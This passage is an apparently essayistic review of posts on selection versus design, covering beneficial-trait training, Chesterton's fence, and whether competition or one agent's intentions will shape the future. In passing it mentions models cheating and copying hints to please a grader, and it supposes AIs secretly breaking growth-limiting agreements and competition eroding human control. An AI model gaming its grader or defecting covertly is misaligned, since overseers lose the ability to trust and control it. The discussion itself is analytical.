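Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a small share of this training improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and that training on health questions alone reduced cheating elsewhere. None of these results fits a simple rule that what selection produces will fail outside its training.

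*Optimisation* also warns that a selected thing need not intend the results it reliably brings about. Its political example is the belief that somebody designed society to keep people from ever owning a house. According to the post, people who believe this are often right that society disadvantages them, but overestimate how much anyone planned it. A rule can survive because it benefits those with the power to keep it, even if none of them thought it through.

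The warning is correct, but it doesn't depend on whether the search used simulation. Engineers design bridges, which have no intentions, and natural selection produced people, who have many. A test that looks only at results will pass both kinds of thing. The post asks whether sycophancy in AI comes from selection or from something more like pursuing a goal, and the 2026 experiments suggest how to find out. The model that copied hints may have just acquired a habit. To see whether it was trying to please its grader, researchers would have to change its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

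The remaining warning is that someone who sees no planning behind a thing may underrate how much searching went into it. The post connects this with Chesterton's fence, the rule that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. Before dropping a tradition that nobody can explain, people should at least estimate how much selection has shaped it.

A finished object seldom shows which candidates were rejected, whether the selection happened in a simulation or in nature. For example, the bent wire of NASA's evolved antennas shows no trace of the simulated tests behind it. The advice about traditions is weakest where it infers how useful a tradition is from how much selection it went through. A tradition may have lasted because it kept people healthy, or because it made them eager to teach it to their children. Either way, it would have gone through many rounds of selection,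 but only the health benefit is a reason to keep it.

### Someone's plan or nobody's

*Intelligence or Evolution?* applies the comparison to the whole future, and is about whether somebody's intentions or competition will explain it better. If one agent's wishes will decide the future, the most important work now is on how to build an agent with good goals. Bargaining, governance and coordination between countries matter more if competition will decide it.

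The case for intelligence is that people very often want something, plan for it and get it, and more capable agents should succeed more often. A reader objected that people are good at making their past behaviour look rational, and asked for a systematic review of how often plans work. The post also concedes that this case neglects rivals, who may want something else. The case for competition is that it explains much of the past, and that the world today looks more like a market than like a single decision-maker. That can continue only if no agent pulls far ahead of the rest, and if the long trend towards larger units, from cells to bodies and from tribes to states, stops before there is only one.

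One reader argued that evolution would end once superintelligent machines existed, because they could use error-correcting codes to copy themselves without mutations. The reader suggested this would take perhaps 0.001 per cent of their resources. Another replied that perfect copying doesn't keep goals stable if the machine's way of reasoning changes.

Even if goals did stay fixed, selection could act without mutation if the agents differed to begin with. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and copy themselves perfectly. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on what it values and grows by 4 per cent. After about 480 years, the first has 99 per cent of the total. In the Price equation, the term for changes in the trait between parent and copy is zero throughout, and the covariance between trait and growth accounts for the whole shift.

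Unlike wolves, these AIs could foresee the result. The one that was losing ground might reinvest more, or the two might agree to limit their growth. Foresight alone would not make them keep such an agreement, because each would still gain by breaking it if the other could not find out or respond. Some fear that competition will gradually take control of society away from people. *Optimisation* mentions a common reply, that this won't happen because nobody wants it. That reply assumes that people can act together to prevent an outcome they don't want.
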